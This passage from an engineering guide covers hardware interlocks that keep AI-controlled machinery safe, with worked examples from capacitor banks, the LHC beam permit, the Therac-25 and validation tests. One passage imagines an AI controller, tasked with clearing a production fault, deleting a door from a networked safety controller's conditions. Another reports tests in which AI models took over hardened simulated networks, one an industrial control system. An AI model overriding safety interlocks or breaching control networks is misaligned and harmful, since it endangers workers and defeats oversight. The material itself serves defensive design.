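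#### Charge inhibit, dump and short

The charge inhibit is a contact between the charger and the capacitor bank that is closed only while the hardware permission is present. When permission disappears, the contact opens first, and then a spring closes the dump switch. If the switch closed first, the charger would keep feeding current into the dump resistor. Both devices move to their safe positions without power, so a mains failure also empties the bank.

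The dump resistor has to absorb the full 50 kJ as heat. If an AI controller charges the bank and cancels ten times in a few minutes, the resistor takes in up to 500 kJ and may burn out. The next dump would then fail. A temperature switch on the resistor can block charging until the resistor has cooled.

Next, a shorting switch connects the terminals directly and stays closed, because capacitors can recover some voltage after a discharge as charge trapped in their insulation returns to the plates. If a 10-kilovolt bank recovered even 1% of its voltage, it would be back at 100 volts. The shorting switch must close only after the dump has finished. If it closed on a full bank through a hundredth of an ohm, the current could approach a million amperes and tear the switch apart.

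#### Proof of discharge

As with the saw, a timer is not enough, so the door should stay locked until a voltmeter connected at the capacitors reads a safe value. A voltmeter with a broken wire also reads zero, so the circuit should check that the reading rose as the capacitors charged and fell as they discharged. In this example, it should read about 3,700 volts after one second of discharge and 1,350 after two.

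The shape of the curve can also reveal a disconnected capacitor. Suppose the bank has ten capacitors in parallel and a fuse disconnects one while it is fully charged. The other nine empty slightly faster than expected, and the voltmeter falls to zero while the tenth still holds 5 kJ. A technician should therefore earth every capacitor separately with an insulated rod before touching any of them.

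#### Permission to charge and permission to fire

The capacitor bank needs two confirmations because its hazards start at different times. Anyone nearby is in danger as soon as charging begins, since the discharge switch can break down and fire by itself. The operator therefore has to make sure the area is empty before giving the first confirmation, which permits charging. The second confirmation covers the workpiece, and the operator gives it after the bank is full and they have checked the setup. If they do not give it within, for example, 30 seconds, the bank should dump its charge.

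### Particle accelerators

#### Search and lock

A particle accelerator can irradiate anyone left in its tunnel, which may have many corners that hide a person from view. Before the beam starts, searchers walk through the area and press buttons in a fixed order. The buttons are at the far ends and in side rooms, so the searchers cannot finish the sequence without going there. They lock each section behind them, and opening a door cancels the search of that section.

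People who enter for a short job each take a personnel key from a panel at the entrance, and the beam cannot start until every key is back. After the search, warning lights and sirens come on before the beam starts, and anyone still inside can press an emergency stop. If the stops are 30 metres apart, nobody is more than 15 metres from one, so a 30-second warning is long enough to reach it even at a slow walk.

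The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has separate systems for protecting people and equipment, as Sakharov explains, but the access system can also trigger the equipment protection system, which removes the beam.

The laser cell could use a small version of this procedure. A search button on the back wall would require the operator to walk past the table, and see any colleague crouching behind it, before shutting the door.

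#### The beam permit at the Large Hadron Collider

The LHC's equipment protection is the most developed example of hardware permission. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (Schmidt, 2016) gives the energy stored in each beam as up to 364 megajoules. The 6 kW laser would take about 17 hours to deliver that much energy. A beam goes round the 26.7-kilometre ring in 89 microseconds, so if the whole beam struck one place in a single turn, the average power would be about 4 terawatts. Simulations predict that the beam could bore about 30 metres into a solid target.

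A person is far too slow to prevent this. The fastest common failure is a power loss in certain magnets near the experiments. It moves the beam by 1σ (σ is the standard measure of the beam's width) in 0.7 milliseconds and by 14σ in 10 milliseconds. The nearest collimators, blocks that catch stray particles, sit about 6σ from the beam's centre. The protection system has to detect the fault and remove the beam in less than a millisecond.

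It does so with a permit signal that travels continuously around the ring. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) describes 17 interlock controllers along these permit loops, and any of them can interrupt the signal. Each beam has two loops, and losing either signal is enough to trigger the removal of the beam:

beam permit = every connected system reports that it is ready AND both loops are intact

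When the signal disappears, fast magnets called kickers steer the beam out of the ring and along an 800-metre line into an absorber block. The kickers must switch on during a gap in the beam, because particles passing through them as they switched on would miss the intended path. The last particle leaves the ring within about three turns, or 270 microseconds, of the interlock signal. That leaves about 0.7 milliseconds to detect the fault.

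The laser cell becomes safe when it loses power, but the LHC has to fire its kicker magnets, which need energy at the moment of the fault. The designers therefore had to ensure that a broken or loose trigger cable makes the kickers fire.

More than 3,600 monitors around the LHC ring detect escaping particles, and other instruments measure the magnet currents. In March 2011 an instrument gave a false reading of the beam's position, and the automatic steering responded by pushing the beam further and further to one side until it was lost. An AI controller with a faulty camera could make the same mistake, however good its reasoning. Schmidt suggests a software check on the steering magnets' settings, which become abnormal even while the position reading looks plausible.

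Schmidt also advises that critical protection should not depend on complex software, an operating system or the general computer network. According to *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017), CERN built its own electronics for the beam interlock because industrial products could not meet the required reaction time or cover such a large site. The permit works the same way whether an operator, a script or an AI agent sent the bad setting.

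#### Rating damage to equipment

The LHC's designers also needed to rate the loss of equipment, which the risk graph for machinery does not cover. They gave each hazard a protection level from 1 to 4, based on its frequency and severity. A loss is catastrophic if repairs take more than 200 days or cost more than 50 million Swiss francs. A power converter failure that deflects the full beam is rated 3 or 4. A measuring wire accidentally passing through a strong beam is rated 1, because the wire is cheap to replace.

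A workshop that cuts irreplaceable parts could make a similar table with its own limits for money and delay. The table would be less precise than the cost calculation for the laser cell, but it needs only rough estimates.

#### Failures that the permit cannot stop

The kickers themselves can misfire, and no signal can overtake a beam they have already deflected, so the LHC relies on absorbers in the beam's likely path. The energy an absorber receives depends strongly on its position. In an example from Schmidt, a 500-megajoule beam suddenly shifts by 1.7σ. A collimator 4σ from the centre would receive 35 megajoules and explode, while one at 6σ would receive less than 0.1 megajoules.

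The permit also leaves the energy of the magnets in place. Sakharov puts this at around 10 gigajoules across the machine, many times the energy of the beams. On 19 September 2008, during magnet tests, an electrical fault caused an arc that wrecked part of the accelerator and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium escaped much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, which shows why a hardware interlock may not protect against failures its designers did not consider. CERN then revised both the analysis and the protection.

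Some accelerators send each pulse of particles through only once, so they have no circulating beam to dump. *The Compact Linear Collider (CLIC)* (2019), a plan for such a machine, describes a "next beam permit" instead. The interlock checks the equipment in the 20 milliseconds between pulses and withholds the next pulse if it finds a fault, but it cannot stop a pulse that has already left. An AI-controlled machine that works in separate strokes, such as a press, can likewise require a fresh permit for every stroke.

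### Where the point of no return lies

The best moment for a confirmation depends on when the action becomes impossible to stop, and on what the hardware can do until then.

| Process | Point of no return | Latest useful confirmation | What hardware can do in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition | The structure begins to fall | Before the breaker touches a load-bearing element | Stop the breaker, if someone notices in time |
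| Blasting | The firing unit sends the fire command | The fire step, with the area clear | Almost nothing |
| Capacitor discharge | The discharge switch closes | Before charging for people's safety, before firing for the workpiece | Dump the charge in seconds |
| LHC beam | A fault moves the beam faster than the kickers can remove it | Before the beam enters the ring | Remove the beam within about three turns |

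In blasting, the irreversible event follows the last confirmation almost immediately, so all checks have to come before that confirmation. With a capacitor bank, operators can still cancel the discharge while the bank is charged. The LHC can safely keep its beams circulating for many hours after people approve the start, because its beam dump is always ready and works without human action.

Demolition is the hardest of the four to protect because no switch on a demolition robot corresponds to the blow after which a wall will fall. In blasting and at a capacitor bank, the operator knows exactly which button makes the action final. For demolition, a cautious engineer can only require confirmation well before the expected point of collapse and prop up the floor above in case that estimate is wrong.

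## What an interlock can and cannot guarantee against software commands

A capacitor bank and a laser cutter each have a contact that must close before the machine can do its work. Because of this, we can specify exactly what the hardware protects against when software issues the commands.

### The guarantee

Let *C* be the command from software and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ the hardware permissions, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. As long as the circuit works,

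energy flows ⇒ *C* = 1 and *P*₁ = *P*₂ = … = *P*ₙ = 1

An interlock prevents energy from flowing if any permission is missing, whatever the software does. It allows energy to flow once all permissions are present, but the action may still be wrong.

A planning error, a hostile takeover and a stuck output all look the same to the contactors, because each can do no more than set *C* to 1. The designer can therefore assume that the AI controller sends "beam on" all the time, and needs no estimate of how often it would really do so. That leaves the failure rate of the circuit. If the circuit fails dangerously λ times per hour, the probability of at least one such failure in *T* hours is

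1 − e^(−λ*T*) ≈ λ*T*

In the laser cell, the combined λ for the contactors, the lightly loaded button and the safety relay is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Over a 20-year service life (175,200 hours), λ*T* is 0.0021, a chance of about 1 in 480.

The guarantee holds only if software cannot open a path for energy around the contact and cannot substitute for the button press that re-energises the contactors. A technician who is tired of walking to the cell after every dip in the mains might break the second condition by adding a relay that lets the control system re-energise the contactors. The guarantee also does not cover energy stored beyond the contact.

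The interlock also must not share a sensor, power supply or network with the system it guards against. If the safety relay and the control system use the same door switch, a stuck switch gives both a false reading. A voltage surge on a shared power supply can damage both, and heavy traffic on a shared network can delay a stop signal.

Finally, software must not be able to forge the permission. A wired button meets this condition if the robot arm cannot reach it, but a touchscreen button does not.

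Real machines often break these premises. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 article on how safety-critical systems had changed in 30 years, Leveson notes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. But an electrician can check most of the premises by tracing the cables against a wiring diagram, which is much easier than predicting what an AI controller will do.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents come close to testing the guarantee, because the same software fault existed in an earlier machine with hardware interlocks and in the Therac-25 without them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

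The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of them. A turntable moved either magnets that spread the electrons or the target and filter for X-rays into the beam. A third position held a mirror, used with a lamp to line up the patient. The main danger was that the machine would fire the beam at the current used for X-rays with neither the target nor the filter in place.

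The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in its successor, the Therac-25, and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. The company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no reason for this figure.

Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses.

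#### Tyler, Texas

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry, and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready", so she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed.

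The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second beam hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Based on later simulations, he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the intended 180. He died of complications five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

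The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared only when she edited quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and the program was supposed to check for edits throughout that time. But it cleared a flag too early, so it stopped checking after the first part of the delay. A separate part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

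The dose display was wrong because the radiation had saturated the ion chambers that measured it. Beyond their limit, they gave a low reading.

#### Yakima, Washington

The January 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. The program added 1 to a counter each time it ran its setup routine, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th pass reset it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes, while the mirror was still in the beam's path. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April.

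AECL had an earlier chance to add an independent check. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and the Canadian regulator wanted a separate turntable sensor, but AECL did not install one at the time.

After the Yakima accident, AECL agreed to fit the Therac-25 with an interlock and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent a catastrophe.

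### What the blown fuses prove

At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students arrived. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the same fault that had caused those accidents. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

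These circuits worked even though nobody knew about the fault, and no designer had to foresee that someone might correct a typing error in under eight seconds. This is strong evidence for the guarantee, stronger than a test in which engineers create faults they have already thought of.

The comparison covers only one fault, however, and the two machines differed in other ways. Leveson and Turner also blame AECL's failure to follow up reports, poor software engineering and unrealistic risk assessments. Interlocks would not have fixed those problems and may have helped to hide one of them, since people had treated the Chicago machine's blown fuses as a nuisance ever since it arrived.

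The circuits on the Therac-20 could detect only physical faults, such as a beam that the magnets were not spreading. If a doctor had prescribed ten times the right dose in the right mode, the magnets would have spread the beam normally and these circuits would not have tripped.

The Therac-25 also had human confirmation, with an operator pressing a key to start each beam and again after each pause. But the key sent its signal to the faulty program, and the dose display the operator relied on was wrong. Neither was independent of the machine. The laser cell's wired button and separate display are meant to avoid this arrangement.

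### Harm that the guarantee does not cover

The laser cell's contactors and safety relay work as designed in the first five cases below, but in the last case someone has changed the design.

#### A permitted command that is wrong

Suppose a customer moves a bolt hole by 12 millimetres, but the AI controller and the operator's job card both still have the old drawing. The operator compares the controller's plan with the card, finds that they match, and confirms, so the laser accurately cuts the old design, with the hole in the wrong place.

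Leveson and Turner judged that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and unplanned-for conditions, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 were unusual. If the same is true of AI-controlled machines, an interlock will let many bad commands through because it can't distinguish them from normal ones. No contactor can reduce this risk, but the workshop can by getting the operator's drawing directly from the customer.

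#### Conditions that change after the check

The operator checks the sheet when it is cold. During a seven-minute job, cutting warms part of it by 50°C. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so a two-metre strip grows 1.2 millimetres. The door and clamps stay shut, so nothing cancels the operator's confirmation, and the machine cuts the last holes in the wrong place.

In the Tyler fault, the program likewise checked for edits and then missed a later one. The best remedy is to replace the single check with a condition that hardware monitors throughout. For example, a switch touching the free edge of the sheet could open the permission circuit if the edge moves more than half a millimetre. Where no sensor is practical, the workshop can divide the job into shorter cuts and let the sheet cool before the operator checks it again.

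#### A false sensor reading

If the switch on the fixture for structural parts closes to require two confirmations, a broken wire leaves the circuit open, just as it would be for a stock sheet. One person can then release the beam on a structural part.

Reversing the switch solves this, so that an open circuit means "two people required" and only a fixture for stock sheets can close it. Metal dust could still jam the switch shut, so a €200,000 part justifies a second sensor of a different type. The designer should also consider how each sensor behaves far outside its normal range, because the ion chambers in the Therac-25 failed at the dose that was most important to detect.

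#### Harmless commands that add up

Suppose the AI controller tries to clean a blocked nozzle by blowing nitrogen through it, and each attempt releases half a cubic metre into a closed cell of 60 cubic metres. One attempt is harmless. If the ventilation has failed and the gases mix evenly, the oxygen level after *n* attempts is

20.9% × e^(−0.5*n*/60)

After nine attempts, the oxygen level is below 19.5%, the threshold below which American workplace rules treat air as oxygen-deficient. After 50, it is below 14%, low enough to impair judgement. When the operator opens the door to see what is wrong, the laser interlock works perfectly, but the operator still walks into air that may make them collapse.

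A contactor does not record earlier commands. A counter would help a little, but the safe number of attempts depends on the ventilation, so it is better to measure the quantity that builds up. The cell's oxygen sensor does this, and it should sound an alarm outside the door as well as close the nitrogen valve. Heat and electrical charge also build up, so they need sensors too.

#### Harm from not acting

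An operator loading a sheet gets a finger caught in a clamp. Releasing the clamps normally requires both a command from the AI controller and a confirmation from the operator. The controller's computer has crashed, so the clamps stay closed when the operator presses the confirmation button.

A rule that requires two consents lets either side block a rescue. The clamps therefore need a control that can free someone, as the outriggers on a demolition robot do. Once the beam and arm have stopped, a person should be able to release the clamps by hand without a command from the AI controller.

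Some machines have to act in order to stop. The Large Hadron Collider has to fire its kicker magnets to remove the beam, and a two-legged robot may fall on someone if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that research on such falls has aimed to keep robots upright or limit the damage, without certifying a commanded stop as a safety function. One recent approach treats stopping as a movement to a position of minimum risk. A simple contactor is not enough for this, because the robot needs working motors and software when something has gone wrong.

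#### A reprogrammed safety controller

Suppose the workshop adds more doors, replaces the relay circuit with a programmable safety controller, and connects that controller to the office network so engineers don't have to walk to it. Someone who gets into the network could delete a door from the list of conditions, and the contactors would then close with that door open. The AI controller could do the same without hostile intent if it had access to the programming software and instructions to clear a fault that was holding up production.

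Malware has already reached safety controllers at an industrial site, and AI is making it easier to break into the networks around those controllers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on attacks against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the newest model's median time as 15.4 hours and median cost as $168.

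The conditions favoured the attacking models because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access than intended. Their target was an administrator's credentials on Windows systems, not a safety controller. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an earlier test closer to machinery, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes Cooling Tower as an industrial control system.

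This evidence shows that a workshop shouldn't count a company network as a barrier, though it doesn't show that a model can reprogram a particular safety controller. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach comparable ability during 2027, and advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

The laser cell's relay circuit has no networked programming port. If a workshop needs a programmable controller, it should choose a model with a physical key switch that blocks changes to its program, lock the key away, and keep the programming port disconnected.

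### The dispute over AI inside the interlock

The laser cell detects people indirectly, by monitoring a door. A camera with a neural network trained to recognise people could detect them directly, but engineers disagree about whether such a system should ever decide that a machine may run.

#### The case for learned detection

Conventional safeguards such as light barriers are crude, stopping a machine whether a person or a cardboard box interrupts the beam. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that such measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, but adds that AI has technical problems of its own. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* says the institute is also developing a camera system that surpasses light barriers.

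Fewer false stops can also improve safety, because workers are less likely to bypass a safeguard that rarely interrupts them. IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* reports that one product virtually eliminates false alarms by combining AI with 3D sensing. This is a claim about a product for sale, but reducing false alarms is a reasonable aim.

Another argument is that the alternative may be a tired human supervisor. In Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), the researcher Marea de Koning points out that boredom, confusion and automation bias make supervisors less effective, and concludes that autonomous mobile machines must become able to manage their own behaviour safely. The evidence on approval fatigue supports the point about supervisors, but it does not show that a neural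 network would do better.

AI sensors can be certified for safety functions, at least at a low level. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces an AI camera sensor certified to safety integrity level (SIL) 1, which the company calls the first of its kind. SIL, like PL, is a scale for the reliability of safety functions. For a function that works continuously or often, SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, a hundred times the limit for PL e, so the small-sheet version of the laser cell could not rely on this sensor.

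#### The case against

To give a neural network a failure rate like a contactor's, someone would have to show how often it misses a person in the actual workplace. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*T*. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, the limit for PL e, would take

*T* = 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

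or more than 3,400 years. A thousand cameras running day and night could do it in three and a half years, but only if the manufacturer never changed the network and the test sites resembled the workshop.

Even that result could mislead, because a network's misses are not random. If it fails to recognise someone in a reflective apron crouching behind a steel sheet, it may miss them every time. The failure rate then depends on what people wear and where they stand. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) write in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* that it is arguably impossible to guarantee that a trained system will work well in conditions it has not met before.

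Adding a second computer does not remove this problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a person detector on two computers that monitor each other. They used a language model during design to turn the text of a safety standard into a rule, which engineers then have to verify. While the robot is running, fixed code applies that rule:

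distance to the person ≥ *v* × *T* + 1.5 × braking distance

Here *v* is the highest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, and *T* is the time the system takes to detect the person and decide. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.15 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the robot must stop when someone comes within 0.6 metres.

The formula is deterministic, but the distance comes from a neural network. If the network misses the person, the code has no distance to compare. The second computer protects against a crash or a broken circuit, but if both computers run the same network on similar images, both will miss the same person. Huang and colleagues have not certified their prototype, and they fairly describe it as a path towards PL d.

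Combining different types of sensor gives better protection. Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, used cameras and radio tags in workers' clothing to supervise a lathe and a robot. But only the cameras can detect a visitor without a tag.

#### Withdrawing permission or granting it

Much of the dispute comes down to one word in the logic. In the laser cell, a camera system could work in either of two ways:

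beam permitted = door interlock agrees AND camera finds nobody

beam permitted = door interlock agrees OR camera finds nobody

Suppose that, with a person inside, the door interlock wrongly permits the beam once in a million times, and the camera misses the person once in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the AND version fails once in a billion times. The OR version fails about once in a thousand, because a camera error alone is enough to permit the beam.

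If the laser can run only when both the door interlock and the camera allow it, a camera that never detects anyone leaves the door interlock as safe as before, but the camera can also cause false stops. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 576,000 in a 16-hour day. If one in 100,000 wrongly shows a person, the laser stops about six times a day, and each stop could spoil a €400 sheet. Requiring three such pictures in a row would prevent nearly all of these stops if the errors are random, but it adds 0.2 seconds to the response. Someone moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time.

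Supporters of learned detection usually want the benefits of OR, such as letting a person enter while the machine keeps working, but critics of learned detection can accept AND with few reservations.

The prototype by Di Paco and colleagues uses both kinds of logic. The AI system can stop the machines, and they also stop if its "AI-Ready" signal disappears or its two output channels disagree. The lathe's conventional safety controller detects these faults. But the robot may work in its collaborative mode, close to people, only while the AI supervision is active, so people's safety in that mode depends partly on the AI. Di Paco and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's performance level is difficult to determine.

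#### Leaving the last word to a deterministic channel

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives non-binding guidance on both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions, such as the laser cell's button, that guard AI-controlled equipment.

Flehmig and colleagues explain that the report classifies AI by its role, from level A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to level D, where it is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety methods work fully for Class I and partly for Class II, but are not sufficient for Class III.

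It suggests three architectures, which designers can combine:

- A conventional backup takes over when it detects an unsafe condition.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to a safe set of actions.
- Several AI systems work in parallel, and a voting program combines their answers.

AI systems that vote on an output may all make the same mistake, and voting alone does not let a deterministic channel overrule them. A deterministic supervisor can overrule them, but only when the output falls outside preset limits. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes such a supervisor for cars, which keeps an AI system's output within a safe range. A wrong output inside that range still gets through, as it would at the laser cell's gateway.

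Flehmig and colleagues apply level D to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks in a closed space, their AI system estimates the size of the leak and predicts how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A separate, conventional system shuts down fuelling when the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. In tests, the predicted concentrations were off by about 0.018 on average, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. The test data came from an experimental channel, not a ship, so the accuracy on board is unknown.

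If the AI misses a leak, the shutdown still works. But both systems use the same hydrogen sensors, so a faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading. Adding the AI does not make the shutdown less reliable, but operators should not treat the AI's forecast as an independent second opinion.

Formal requirements are still being developed. The first part of a planned specification will cover AI within safety functions and conventional functions that protect against AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

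A demolition robot on an open site has no door to provide the deterministic channel, but a laser scanner can provide it instead. The scanner measures distances and stops the machine when anything, whether a person or a falling brick, enters the area the machine needs for stopping. A learned detector can watch a wider area and slow the machine when someone approaches. If the detector misses the person, the scanner still stops the machine, provided its protected area is large enough for full speed. Dust and rubble will cause some unnecessary stops, and the AI should not be allowed to override them.

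## Testing the interlock before the machine goes into service

An interlock that has never worked can look exactly like a good one. If an electrician bridges the laser cell's door switch by mistake, the cell still cuts steel perfectly, and nobody notices until someone opens the door during a cut. The workshop therefore has to test the interlock before the first production job, starting with drawings and adding real energy only at the end:

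1. Review the design against its written requirements.
2. Work through the faults that each component could have.
3. Connect the real relay and controllers to a simulated machine.
4. Build the whole circuit, with a dummy load in place of the laser.
5. Test the finished cell on site at full energy.

A missing door contact takes a minute to correct on a drawing, but at full energy it could blind the person who discovers it.

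Engineers call this work validation, and ISO 13849-1 has included the rules for it since the 2023 edition. According to DGUV, every safety function needs an analysis and at least a functional test, whatever its circuit category. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) adds that the testers should, if possible, not have designed the circuit, and that their independence should increase with the performance level. A small workshop would do well to hire an outside engineer to validate a PL e laser cell. It should also write down each pass criterion before testing, because a doubtful result is easy to excuse once the machine is ready to work.

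### Reviewing the design

For each requirement, the reviewer finds the parts of the drawing that meet it. If the requirement is "Opening the door removes the laser's power within 100 milliseconds", the reviewer finds the door switches, the relay and the contactors, and looks up their response times in the data sheets. If no part of the drawing meets a requirement, a protection is missing.

DGUV also suggests asking whether a signal from an ordinary controller can override one from a more reliable safety part. On an AI-controlled machine, the reviewer can check this by tracing every cable and data link from the AI controller. None should end at the relay's button, reset or feedback inputs.

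This review should catch a weakness in the laser cell's circuit. The relay switches both contactors at the same moment, so one surge of current could weld both. To prevent this, the December 2025 draft revision of ISO 13849-2 includes staggered switching among its basic safety principles. If Q2 closes last and opens first, only Q2 switches the load, and Q1 stays in good condition as a backup. However, if Q2 has welded, a stagger of 50 milliseconds would keep the laser on for 150 milliseconds instead of 100. If staggering is not technically possible, the draft allows overload protection such as a fuse instead.

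### Working through the fault lists

The designer next asks what happens when each component fails. ISO 13849-2 lists the faults to consider and the conditions under which a designer may exclude one, meaning treat it as impossible. These entries from the draft matter to the laser cell:

| Part | Fault | May the designer exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | A wire breaks | No |
| Cable | Two wires touch | Yes, for example if they run in separate cables |
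| Button | A contact does not open | Only with a direct-opening contact, and not at PL e |
| Contactor | The contacts do not open | No |
| Contactor | A normally open and a normally closed contact are closed together | Yes, if a mechanical link prevents it |

The check for a welded contactor relies on the last exclusion, so the workshop cannot save money by fitting contactors without linked contacts.

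The button has two contacts but only one plunger, which can jam and hold both contacts closed. At PL e, the designer is not allowed to rule out this fault. The relay acts only when the button is released, so it does not act while the plunger is jammed.

For category 4, the designer also has to consider combinations of faults. The workshop does not have to recheck the internal parts of a safety relay that the manufacturer has validated, but it still has to check how it connected and configured the relay.

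### Adding energy in stages

In the simulation stage, engineers test the actual safety relay, gateway and control system that will go into the cell, while a computer imitates the door, arm and laser. This is called hardware-in-the-loop simulation. The computer can open the simulated door at a thousand different moments during a cut, which would take days with a real door and might wear it out.

The engineer then installs the finished circuit in the cell and connects it to a bank of heating elements instead of the laser's power supply. The heaters draw about the same current, so the contactors switch a realistic load, but a failed test only heats the air. For the 10-kilovolt capacitor bank described earlier, the engineer can charge the bank to only 100 volts, where it holds 5 joules instead of 50,000.

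Heating elements do not reproduce the surge that the laser's power supply draws as its capacitors fill, which can weld a contact, or the electrical noise from the robot's drives, which can disturb the relay. For the last stage, the tester aims the beam at a cooled absorber, stands behind a screen and pulls the door open with a cord. A light sensor measures how long the beam lasts after the door switch opens. The tester repeats this 20 times and compares the slowest result with the limit.

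### Injecting faults into the laser cell

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the circuit reacts as the analysis predicts. The laser cell should go through these tests with the dummy load connected. The times are illustrative.

| Fault | How the tester creates it | Expected reaction | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welded contactor | Clamp Q1 shut during a run, then repeat with Q2 | The other contactor ends the run, and the relay refuses the next confirmation | Current stops within 150 milliseconds, and ten presses produce no power |
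| Broken wire | Disconnect one wire of the door or emergency-stop circuit during a run | Both contactors open | Current stops within 100 milliseconds and returns only after repair, reset and a new confirmation |
| Short between channels | Connect the two emergency-stop channels to each other | The relay's test pulses reveal the short, and both contactors open | They open within the relay's stated detection time and stay open until someone removes the short and presses reset |
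| Stuck button | Hold the button down, open and shut the door, then let go | None, because the press began before the door closed | No power until a complete new press and release |
| Lost feedback | Disconnect the mirror-contact wire; in a separate test, bridge its terminals | The relay refuses the next confirmation, or opens the contactors if it finds the bridge | No further run starts in either test |
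| Power dip | Interrupt the control voltage for 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds, then lower it to 60% | The run continues, or both contactors open and stay open | Power never returns without a new confirmation |

The feedback test needs to cover both a broken wire and a bridge. A relay that checks the feedback only before closing the contactors detects a broken wire but not a bridge, which makes the contactors appear permanently open. A better relay also checks that the feedback disappears while the contactors are closed.

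The power dip could expose a problem with wiring the mirror contacts in series, which looks harmless on the drawing. If the voltage falls just far enough for Q1 to drop out while Q2 and the relay keep working, Q2 alone keeps the feedback circuit open, and the relay can't detect that Q1 has dropped out. When the voltage recovers, Q1 closes again and the laser resumes a half-finished cut without a new confirmation. Nobody is in danger because the door is still shut, but the sheet may be scrap. Giving each contactor its own feedback input solves the problem.

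### Testing the commands an AI controller could send

DGUV describes an extended functional test for software at PL d and e, in which the tester supplies unusual, invalid or wrongly ordered inputs. Standards provide no fault lists for software, so the designer has to choose these inputs, and an AI controller may eventually send almost any command at almost any time.

#### Every command in every state

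The most systematic test sends each command in each machine state while at least one permission is missing. Suppose the control system accepts 60 commands and the machine has five states: cutting, loading, setup, maintenance and recovery after a stop. The tester tries each command at its lowest permitted value, at its highest and at one value beyond the limit, which gives 60 × 5 × 3 = 900 cases. At least one of the three permissions (door, emergency stop and confirmation) can be missing in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways, so the full test has 900 × 7 = 6,300 cases and takes three and a half hours at two seconds per case.

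The cell passes if no current reaches the dummy load in any of the test cases. The tester should check this with a separate current sensor, because a log contains only what the software recorded. The tester should then disconnect the gateway and send the same commands straight to the control system, since the interlock has to work without the gateway.

#### Random and malformed commands

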